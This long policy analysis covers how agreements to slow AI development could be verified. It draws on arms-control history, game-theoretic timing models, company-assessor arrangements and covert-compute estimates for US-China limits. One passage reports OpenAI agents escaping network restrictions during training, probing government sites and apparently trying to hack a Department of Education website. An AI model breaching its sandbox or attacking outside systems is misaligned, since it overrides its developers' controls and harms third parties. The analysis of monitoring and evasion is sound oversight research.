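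There is good evidence of such manipulation. Krass reports in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI study, that President Nixon told his chief negotiator to demand on-site inspection if Moscow proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. The negotiator thought Nixon must have known that the Soviets would almost certainly refuse. A 1993 article on later nuclear testing talks, also called *The politics of verification*, concludes that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw.

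The uncertainties were often real, which made them useful. A government could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley points out that opponents of a ban assumed the most favourable geology for a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard the trick would be and what would happen to a government caught trying it. Seismologists could estimate how much a cavity would muffle a blast, but they couldn't determine from this how much risk a country should accept.

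Gallagher recommends more joint decisions about verification and more attention to reassurance. These changes would help parties that both want an agreement, but would do little about those who, like the Joint Chiefs, mainly want to keep testing.

### Why access that shortens the lag can prevent a deal

Khrushchev told the Americans that more than three inspections a year would amount to spying. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this kind of fear is the main reason governments seldom limit their weapons, even when a limit would leave both sides better off.

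In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may monitor it. A deal saves the two of them a total of *S* by avoiding an arms race or a war. In each short round, the first state can pay *k* for an attempt to arm, which succeeds with probability *s* and then brings a gain of *W*. A successful attempt is obvious to everyone, and monitors detect a failed one with probability *D*. Either way the deal ends, and the cheat loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*. If discounting within a round is negligible, cheating does not pay when

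[*s* + *D*(1 − *s*)]*S* ≥ *sW* − *k*.

With invented values of *S* = 20, *W* = 50 and *k* = 1, monitors need only an 11% chance of detecting an attempt that has a 10% chance of success. They need a 31% chance if the attempt has a 20% chance of success, and 57% if it has a 30% chance. The faster a state can arm, the higher its rival's chance of detecting the attempt must be. Monitors of an AI agreement would need a higher chance still, because a violator could keep a successful internal model secret.

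Greater access also gives the monitoring state information that would help it in a conflict. With enough of this information, it would rather use it than keep the deal, so the inspected state will not allow that much access. Suppose the most access it will allow gives a 40% chance of detection. A deal is then possible at the two slower speeds but not at the fastest, where monitors need a 57% chance. Both states would gain from a deal at the fastest speed, but the inspection it requires would reveal more than the inspected state can safely allow.

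Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always possible, however fast one side can arm and however slowly the other responds. With perfect monitoring, the slower side is no worse off militarily than it would be without a deal. This finding is too optimistic for an agreement to pace AI, because a developer that has slowed down needs time to restart and can fall behind even if it learns of a violation on the first day.

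Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office, because it had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes. But the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States went to war in 2003.

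Between the world wars, Britain's naval leaders accepted limits on large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but resisted inspections of land and air forces. Britain's stocks of war material were so low that inspectors might have shown France how little a British promise of military help was worth.

The INF treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes reduce what inspectors learn without making inspections ineffective. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and place, then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, the Americans proposed access to a single factory and designed a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The Soviet leadership decided that inspections would embarrass its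 generals more than weaken its forces.

Coe and Vaynman think that domestic disputes over verification mostly follow from this trade-off, because hawks demand more access than the other side can safely give. That explains Khrushchev's position in 1963 better than Washington's. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep testing, and better protection for secrets would not have won them over. Gallagher's account fits the American side better.

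### Where AI computing falls

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe classify 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. The second property matters because someone inspecting a widely used technology will see a great deal besides the weapon.

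| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognize | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements monitored by intelligence services or limited inspections |
| Military use hard to recognize | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and space weapons since 1970: no agreements |

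They call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Biological weapons have also been there since the 1950s. Governments banned them in a treaty, but without a means of verification. A technology can move between the groups. In 1964 Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, and talks on a missile freeze failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were not, so the superpowers could limit missiles without inspectors. Satellites moved the other way as they took on more military and commercial tasks, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

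The satellite case is weaker evidence than it looks. Krass's SIPRI chapter cites analysts who had made a strong case that a ban on anti-satellite weapons would be highly verifiable. It also cites an assessment that many of the Reagan officials who called the ban unverifiable opposed any such ban. They may have used the technology as an argument for a decision they had already made.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall in the dead zone. Inspectors could learn its purpose only by examining the software in depth, and governments would refuse to allow that because so many of their other systems use the same software. They suggest regulating what governments do with AI instead of what they possess, but acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Such rules would fail the timing test for any model that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

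However, their forecast concerns military applications, and their 24 technologies exclude components such as microprocessors. An agreement on computing does not require inspectors to separate military from civilian AI. Daley places frontier computing "uneasily between" missiles and biotechnology, because a large data centre is a conspicuous industrial plant, but the same chips may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and armed forces.

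How much inspectors must learn depends on the rule. Counting chips at declared sites is easy and reveals fairly little, much like counting missiles. To enforce a cap on the size of training runs, inspectors have to know what the chips are doing, and the records that show this may also show how a company trains its models. A limit on how much research AI may do falls in the dead zone, because inspectors could enforce it only by reading experiments and code.

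### How the problems feed each other

In August 2026 Daley argued that these difficulties reinforce one another. A government that fears espionage restricts what monitors may see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. In the other country, opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand a stricter standard. Monitors then ask for more access, which increases the fear of espionage.

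AI makes each step worse. A monitor with good analytical tools could infer the timing of a laboratory's experiments from summary reports on chip use, or learn from outages how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, power use and hiring records, even a narrow report could reveal when a new model was due. The inspected government also has to worry about what future AI systems will extract from data it hands over today. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, it lets a monitor detect more violations with the same access, but it also reduces how much access is safe to give.

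Daley proposes three remedies. The first is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that evidence of compliance is separate from other information and the inspected party can check what monitors collected and kept. Designers would have to test what leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. He cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but admits that nobody knows whether the same methods would work against a government.

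His second remedy is to test claims of evasion before they dominate the debate. Testers would agree in advance on what a cheat might do, disclose who pays them, repeat one another's work and publish their margins of error. A panel that both governments trusted would handle methods too sensitive to publish. Such testing would have helped with the underground cavities, where each camp could pick its own assumptions.

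The third is joint testing before negotiating positions harden. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is developing too fast for that, so Daley wants laboratories, chip makers and government agencies to run short rounds of trials, which could begin unofficially.

He claims only that these measures would slow the cycle. The INF talks suggest that negotiators can sometimes do better, since they moved from inspections neither side could accept to a workable system in a few years. But they had to protect the design of a missile, which a sensor at a factory gate need not reveal, whereas a training run's most valuable secrets are in the same computations that monitors need to check.

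### Whether political will is enough

Supporters of Whole-Lab Inspection are more confident. They think it could verify a slowdown now and that only political will is missing. History partly supports them. According to Coe and Vaynman, even France, which was inclined to be strict, admitted that intrusive supervision of German forces after the First World War had worked, though the supervisors had no satellites or computers. Chayes notes that before the 2003 invasion, UN inspectors in Iraq were closer to the truth than American intelligence.

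But Germany accepted its supervisors because it had lost a war. Governments with a choice have been much less willing, including those that had asked for inspections. In 1986 Gorbachev moved further towards inspections on demand than Washington was ready to go. The US Senate later attached 28 conditions to the treaty banning chemical weapons, including a right to refuse such inspections on national security grounds and a rule that no samples could leave the country. Chinese inspectors reading the internal messages and code of an American AI company would learn far more than they could from a chemical sample.

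*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* takes a position between these views. It finds that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and that each replaced a weaker one. It therefore recommends starting AI verification with an incomplete system that has the legal powers to expand quickly once governments want it to. But it also calls for substantial preparation, especially on secure ways to check chips without exposing what they compute.

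This is the most convincing of the three positions. Inspectors with notebooks could probably catch a large violation at a declared site, so missing technology is a poor reason to delay a first agreement. But political will partly depends on technology, because governments would be more willing to admit inspectors if it protected their secrets.

Political will also depends on how much governments fear a race. In the example with the fastest arming, monitors needed a 57% chance of detection when a deal saved the two sides a combined 20. If each side valued avoiding a race by 10 more, the combined saving would be 40 and monitors would need only about a 7% chance, well below the 40% that the inspected state could safely allow. If only one side did, the saving would be 30 and monitors would need a 24% chance, provided that side was willing to pay the other to comply.

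## Worked assessment: a pact between two AI companies

Companies can admit inspectors without waiting for a treaty. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. We can use some real delays from their experience in the example of companies A and B. Suppose again that A and B agree to limit pretraining loss for both internal and deployed models. A advances at half speed under the limit, while B secretly breaks it and advances at full speed. The violation starts on the day B begins its forbidden training run.

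By the estimate in step one, B needs twelve months to build a decisive lead at the old pace of progress, but only six if progress is now twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, told a House of Commons committee in a letter of 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Six months is therefore the better figure for frontier companies today.

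### If rivals see only released models

Without inspectors, A can test B's products but not its internal models. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use their newest models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Their example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyberattack abilities, which Anthropic used internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), and released it seven months later.

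The table uses these gaps for a short and a long case. The other figures are assumptions. The training run takes three or four months, in line with outside estimates for large runs. A then needs two weeks to a month to test the new product and conclude that B could not have built it lawfully, and three months to respond.

| Stage | Short case (months) | Long case (months) |
|---|---|---|
| B trains the forbidden model | 3 | 4 |
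| B uses it internally before release | 1.5 | 7 |
| A tests the released model | 0.5 | 1 |
| A responds, without preparation | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 8 | 15 |
| Margin if a decisive lead takes 12 months | 4 to spare | 3 too late |
| Margin if it takes 6 months | 2 too late | 9 too late |

At the old pace, whether A responds in time depends on the length of the period of internal use, but at the new pace A is too late in both cases. Even if A had prepared its response and needed only five weeks, it would miss the deadline in the short case by about five days.

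B could also never release the forbidden model, in which case A would never get to test it and the detection lag would have no upper limit. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI fear their unreleased models are too unsafe to release. Both companies have models far stronger than their public ones, according to Raw Story's summary of the Axios report, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models* (2026).

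B could even profit from the forbidden model without revealing it, by training a smaller model on its answers and selling the smaller one. A might mistake the improvement for lawful progress in post-training. A pact that relies on testing released models is therefore inadequate at any pace, because B can choose a gap long enough to defeat it.

### How fast news of OpenAI's pauses travelled

A might hear of a violation before any release. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some idea of how fast news about training gets out of a company. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with software tools.

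The pause was public by 26 September, when the Associated Press reported it (Condon 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This was six days after the incident and fewer than six days after the decision to pause. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Radar Digital reported this on 24 October (*OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026), so the restart became public within 23 days.

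The timing of the earlier pause is less clear. Axios reported that on 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. Condon puts the first halt in July, after the company disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Either OpenAI stopped some work weeks before it announced the August pause, or one of the dates is wrong. A rival enforcing a pact would need to know which of these is true.

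OpenAI chose to tell the public in all these cases, so they show how quickly information comes out when a company wants to share it. A company gets credit for caution when it announces a pause, but it has good reason to stay quiet if it secretly resumes work. Less flattering news took longer to come out. OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had acted unexpectedly on government websites.

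Outsiders did find one possible incident themselves. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. An outsider could notice the attempt because it reached someone else's computers, but a training run inside B's own data centre would leave no such trace.

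### What employees might reveal

The Axios report shows that employees will talk about internal models even when their company would rather they didn't. But a rumour that B has a much stronger internal model does not prove a violation, because A would also need to know when B trained it and whether its pretraining loss was below the limit.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose 200 employees know that B's run breaks the pact, and each independently has a 0.5% chance each month of telling a credible outsider. There is a 63% chance that somebody talks in the first month, and only a 5% chance that nobody has talked after three months. If only 20 people know, that 5% rises to 74%. These percentages are invented, but B does benefit from telling fewer people, and it can tell fewer as AI takes over more of the work.

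Researchers often move between AI companies, and California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid employees from joining a competitor. But a researcher who moved from B to A would still owe B confidentiality, and B could sue A for using B's trade secrets. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to senior colleagues, but not someone who tips off a competitor about a broken private agreement.

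A and B could fill that gap by naming an outside assessor that any employee can report suspected violations to, and by promising not to punish or sue anyone who does. OpenAI currently does nearly the opposite. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who approach it and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, but a nervous employee would still have to let the company know about the conversation.

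### What the assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI can see and publish

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's findings.

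This is an improvement on the previous terms. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it did not do so or redact anything.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, whom it introduced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In September, Altman had promised employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme falls well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. They do see some material that outsiders rarely get, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring records.

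| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit on reporting |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much AI speeds up research | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
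| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of model alignment | Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Nobody designed these arrangements to verify a pact between rivals, and none of them requires anyone to inform a rival of anything. METR's arrangement with Anthropic gives the broadest access, so it would be the most likely to reveal a forbidden run. Publishing the proof would be harder, because a rival would need compute and training information to confirm a violation, and Anthropic lists both among the things it cannot share publicly.

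Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November report to remove information that, as METR explains, "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. When the House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White refused to supply the missing material and accepted that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work. A competitor would be unlikely to get more information than the committee did.

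The outside evaluations planned at OpenAI are too narrow to verify a limit on pretraining loss. METR will examine one reinforcement learning run, so it might never see a secret pretraining run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to work at the company for four months, looking for models that subvert control. They could miss a violation, because a model can break the limit and still behave well.

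Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, starting in early December, with access to at least one internal-only model. If that model broke a pact, Transluce could not publish its results about the model. It would give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people who oversee OpenAI might learn of the violation while the rival company did not.

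### The time budget with assessors

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives one useful measurement of how long an outside finding takes to appear. It concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, and METR published it on 5 November, 113 days later. Such a conclusion is much like a finding that a company has broken a pact, although METR was reviewing a whole risk assessment and had no reason to rush out a warning.

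The next table compares that reporting time with a two-week deadline for the assessor to notify the other company. It assumes that the assessor recognizes the violation a month after B's run begins. In the last column, A has also prepared its response in advance.

| Stage | Assessor publishes as slowly as METR did (months) | Assessor must notify A (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor recognizes the violation | 1 | 1 |
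| A learns of it | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| A responds | 3 | 1.2 |
| Total | 7.7 | 2.7 |
| Margin if a decisive lead takes 12 months | 4.3 to spare | 9.3 to spare |
| Margin if it takes 6 months | 1.7 too late | 3.3 to spare |

At today's pace, whether verification is adequate depends on the reporting time. The 113 days may include some of the time METR needed to recognize the problem, but A would still be too late if the first month were left out. If the response were prepared in advance but the report came no sooner, the pact would survive with a margin of only four days. With a duty to notify, the pact would survive even at the high end of METR's range, where a decisive lead takes four months, if the assessor recognized the violation within about ten weeks.

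The same change affects whether B gains by cheating. In the repeated game with the larger head start, which uses invented payoffs, B complied if the total delay was no more than about seven months. The delay is slightly over that limit in the short case without assessors (eight months) and with slow reporting (7.7 months), but 2.7 months is well under it.

### Turning evaluators into inspectors

To detect a violation within a month, the assessor would need records of every large computing job, including jobs on rented chips. B might train the forbidden model at a cloud company where the assessor has no staff, but an accountant with access to B's books could find the bill. The assessor would also measure the pretraining loss of each new model on a text sample both companies had accepted.

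Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk about verifying commitments. Companies rarely make safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong argument against a pact that lets each company develop as fast as its safety work allows, because the assessor would have to judge that work. It is weaker against a limit on loss or computing, which the assessor can measure.

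Every two weeks, the assessor could tell A in a very short message that it had found no violation, that it had found one, or that B had refused access. B would have no right to redact this message, which would reveal almost nothing about B's methods. If no message came, A would treat that as a warning.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR has. Regular messages would also answer part of this criticism, because A would know within two weeks if B threw the assessor out. Independence is harder to secure. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. A and B could each choose the assessor that works inside the other. Six people might be enough to check computing records,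 but probably not to follow thousands of experiments.

### Competition law and the missing enforcer

A pact between competitors may be illegal, as Lawfare has warned. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals plainly agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A and B could argue that they are limiting only a dangerous method of development and can still sell as much as they like. But a court might refuse to count safety in the pact's favour, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. In that case, a society of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would endanger the public.

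The companies could ask the Justice Department in advance whether it intended to challenge the pact. A favourable letter would not stop customers from suing for three times their losses, so lasting protection would probably require a law. Keeping the assessor's messages short would also reduce the legal risk, because competitors can break competition law by exchanging detailed plans, even if they agree on nothing.

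If the pact were lawful, A and B could each deposit money with a trustee. If the assessor found that one company had violated the pact, the trustee would pay that company's deposit to the other. In the repeated game, a deposit of a little more than four months' earnings would deter B even with the slow reporting in the table. If the pact were illegal, B could sue to recover its deposit, and A could deter B only by threatening to race.

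Racing limits B's lead but doesn't stop B from finishing its model. Suppose A and B made the pact because any model beyond the limit might be uncontrollable. B's violation would then become significant when its three-month run ended. A's prepared response would take effect about ten days before that, which is early enough, but it would only return A to full speed. Stopping B's run would take a court or a government. The assessor's notice would arrive six weeks into the run, leaving a regulator about six weeks to order B to stop and make sure that it did.

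## Worked assessment: US-China limits and a hidden national project

Company B would struggle to hide a forbidden training run from an assessor in its own offices, but a government that meant to cheat would use sites the other side has never visited. The most detailed public estimates of what it could achieve there are in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project scenario discussed in step three, published in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Under Plan A, the United States and China delay it from about 2030 to 2040.

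Under the terms described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries. In the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts and use those models for safety research.

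### What the published figures measure

The plan's supplement on covert projects first estimates how much computing power China could divert. It assumes that China starts hiding chips a year before the deal and that both governments act competently. The authors are 80% confident that China could then acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They consider later discovery separately, and use a model of AI progress to estimate how fast the project would advance with the hidden chips. They disagreed among themselves about the inputs and call their uncertainty substantial.

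People cite several figures from this work. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the last column converts each figure to that total.

| Published figure | What it measures | Out of 200 million |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100-equivalents | The project's assumed size in the scenario's branch about Chinese cheating | 0.25% |
| 0.5% of world computing power | The median estimate of what China could divert | 1 million |
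| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The median stock at the start of the deal, before any discovery | 0.75% |
| 98.5% of chips traced | The share of existing chips that the two governments could find | 3 million untraced |

The second and third figures are probably the same estimate, because 1.5 million is 0.5% of 300 million. If the world's stock doubled every year, it would reach 300 million seven months into 2029. The 98.5% corresponds to the pessimistic end of the range, since the remaining 1.5% is close to the upper estimate of 1.4%. Astral Codex Ten assumes that China has hidden all the untraced chips, which is cautious because some would be broken or belong to owners with nothing to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, say that about 99% of AI computing power is in large data centres that owners could declare. That figure describes where the chips are, and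 an owner could still decline to declare them.

The scale of chip smuggling into China shows that 500,000 hidden chips is not an extravagant assumption. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so on the median estimate more than half of the smuggled chips appear in neither. However, smugglers only had to get past export controls, while a hidden project would also have to keep its chips out of sight for years afterwards.

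The authors are less precise about discovery. One thinks the other side would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips at some point, and would be very confident by 2040 that no such project existed, thanks to better lie detectors and ways of checking computations without exposing them. Another puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two-thirds, even in a world with AI as capable as top human experts, so the confidence about 2040 depends partly on technology that may not be invented.

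### Why Plan A adds chips and slows algorithms

A reader asked why a hidden Chinese project would need until about 2044 to finish work that the leading companies had been a year from completing. An author replied that computing power drives progress, and that about half of the world's 200 million chips would otherwise be doing AI research. The hidden project's 500,000 chips would be about 0.5% of that 100 million. Astral Codex Ten estimates that such a project would need "somewhere north of a decade".

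Plan A has developers publish their training code and algorithms so that outsiders can check their safety claims, and keep only the trained models and some data secret. A hidden project could also use the published algorithms to get more out of its existing chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated, in a finding that RAND repeats, that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, roughly a threefold gain each year. Ten years of threefold gains would let one chip do the work of 59,000.

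The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that algorithms are easy to copy, while computing power is physical and governments can restrict access to it. Plan A therefore lets the declared developers advance mainly by adding chips under guard, and its regulators hold back new algorithms.

One author estimated how much progress would reach a hidden project under three disclosure policies. He assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from extra training, which leaks only if someone steals the finished models.

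| Policy | Algorithm and data progress that leaks | Total progress that leaks | Safety-relevant information that gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish nearly all code and algorithms | 67% | 38% | 90% |
| Let isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Let auditors send only a periodic yes or no | 14% | 7% | 0% |

His table labels the first column of percentages as progress "defended", but his totals follow only if those percentages are the share that leaks. With full publication, 10% of the models' value would also leak, which gives (67% + 10%) ÷ 2, or about 38%. The share that leaks would be only 10% if all progress came from computing power, and 67% if it all came from algorithms and data.

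But adding chips makes inspection harder. Plan A aims for 99.99% confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9% of computing power. If the world has 200 million chips, the unverified 0.1% is 200,000 chips. If it has 2 billion, the unverified 0.1% is 2 million, which is more than the median hidden project. Inspectors would then have to verify 99.99% of all chips to bring the unverified number back down to 200,000. The extra chips would also speed up any race that followed a breakdown, which is the reason for the plan, described in step three, to destroy them.

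### When the agreement fails the timing test

The published estimates are enough for a rough test. Plan A takes full effect about a year before racing would have produced superintelligence, and the declared developers spread that year of progress over ten. They therefore advance at 10% of frontier speed. Suppose that a project's own speed grows with the square root of its chips, so that four times as many chips make it twice as fast, and that it also receives whatever leaks:

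hidden speed = √(hidden chips ÷ 100 million) + leakage × 10%.

Without leaks, a project with 500,000 chips advances at 7% of the frontier's speed, so it needs 14 years to make one year of frontier progress. If it starts in 2030, it finishes in 2044, the date the reader took from the scenario. With 38% leakage, the same project needs only nine years, so this test is somewhat harsher than the paper's model.

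The violation becomes significant when the hidden project is six months of frontier progress ahead of the declared developers or reaches superintelligence before them, whichever comes first. Suppose the other side has a 10% chance of finding the project each quarter, the figure used in step two for a well-hidden site, and then needs a year to confirm the discovery, decide what to do and shut the project down. The agreement passes if the chance of a timely response is at least 90%, the level company A needed when it thought there was a 50% chance that B would cheat.

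With a million chips, 0.5% of the total, the project moves at 13.8% of frontier speed and reaches superintelligence after 7.2 years. The other side has to find it within 6.2 years and has a 93% chance of doing so. The next table changes only the project's size.

| Hidden chips | Hidden speed | Time to significance | Chance of a timely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7% | Declared developers get there first | Not needed |
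| 500,000 | 11% | 9.2 years | 97% |
| 1 million | 14% | 7.2 years | 93% |
| 1.5 million | 16% | 6.2 years | 89% |
| 3 million | 21% | 4.5 years | 77% |

The agreement fails once the project has more than about 1.4 million chips, which is within the supplement's range. Below about 380,000 chips, the project never overtakes the declared developers.

In the following table the project has a million chips again, and either the leakage or the detection rate changes.

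| Change | Time to significance | Chance of a timely response |
|---|---|---|
| 10% leaks (all progress from computing power) | 9.1 years | 97% |
| 67% leaks (all progress from algorithms and data) | 6.0 years | 88% |
| Detection rate of 27% a quarter | 7.2 years | Over 99% |
| Detection rate of 5% a quarter | 7.2 years | 72% |
| Detection rate of 2% a quarter | 7.2 years | 40% |

The agreement fails if leakage exceeds about 55%, so the decision to advance through chips instead of algorithms could determine whether it passes. The detection rate, which is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, has to stay above roughly 9% a quarter. One critic of Plan A guesses that espionage would have more than a 70% chance of exposing a covert project. If that means 70% over 6.2 years, the rate is under 5% a quarter, and other sources of evidence would have to supply the rest.

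Electricity use might help expose a hidden project, but less so each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, so a million would need 1.3 GW, the output of a large nuclear power station. It notes that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, matching a million H100s with chips from 2028 would take about 80 MW. A naval reactor can produce that much, so a government could run the project off the grid. It could also divide the chips among ten or more sites, each within the range of 10,000 to 100,000 that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out.

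In reality, a bigger project is easier to detect because it has more buildings and staff. If each chip adds equally to the risk of discovery, a project with 3 million chips has a 27% chance of being discovered each quarter, and the other side has a 97% chance of responding in time. With 500,000 chips, those chances fall to 5% and 82%. A careful violator would therefore build a project only just large enough to overtake the declared developers. Inspectors who concentrated on the largest possible diversion would be preparing for a project that such a violator would not build.

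If the response to the million-chip project took six years, about as long as the Krasnoyarsk dispute, the chance of a timely response would drop from 93% to 41%. Starting the agreement late would also lower that chance. If only six months of frontier progress remained before superintelligence, the project would need 3.6 years instead of 7.2, and the chance of a timely response would be 67%. The AI Futures Project's researchers also want an early start, because covert projects worry them much more once AI is doing most AI research.

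Cheating may still be unattractive. If a decisive lead is worth 100 and the agreement is worth 10, the formula for a secret lead that ends the game implies that a 7% chance of success is too small to tempt a government, even without a penalty. If the detection rate is 5% a quarter, the project succeeds 28% of the time, and deterring it takes a penalty of about 25.

### One author's odds

One of Plan A's authors estimates an overall chance of around 20% that a covert project overtakes the agreement or comes close enough to force the other parties to act. For the chance that the agreement breaks down, he relies on the colleague's estimate from step three, about 50% over ten years. He considers a breakdown the bigger danger, although he thinks its results would be slightly less bad.

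Both numbers are judgments, because nobody has a record of similar agreements to calculate them from. The 20% is also more pessimistic than it looks, because the same author says that neither side may be likely to attempt a large covert project. If the chance of an attempt were 50%, an attempted project would have to succeed, or nearly succeed, 40% of the time to produce an overall risk of 20%. In the timing test, that 40% corresponds to a detection rate of 3% to 4% a quarter.

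A government that expects the agreement to collapse anyway has less to lose by cheating. If a 50% chance of breakdown cut the agreement's value from 10 to 5, even a project with a 7% chance of success would be slightly tempting, and deterring it would take a penalty of about 2.4.

### A full halt

Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop AI progress rather than manage it, keeping their cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and their limits on research and unmonitored chips until people knew how to build superintelligence safely. MIRI's researchers consider the risk of catastrophe unacceptable on the other paths they have studied. If nobody knows how long the safety problem will take to solve, a plan that schedules superintelligence for 2040 could reach that date without a solution.

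Under a halt, the declared developers make no progress, so nothing new leaks, but any progress by a hidden project puts it ahead. The table compares the two plans under the same assumptions as before, including a starting point one year of frontier progress away from superintelligence.

| Hidden chips | Slowdown: six-month lead | Slowdown: superintelligence | Halt: six-month lead | Halt: superintelligence |
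|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Not by 2040 | Not by 2040 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 500,000 | Not by 2040 | 9.2 years | 7.1 years | 14 years |
| 1 million | Not by 2040 | 7.2 years | 5 years | 10 years |

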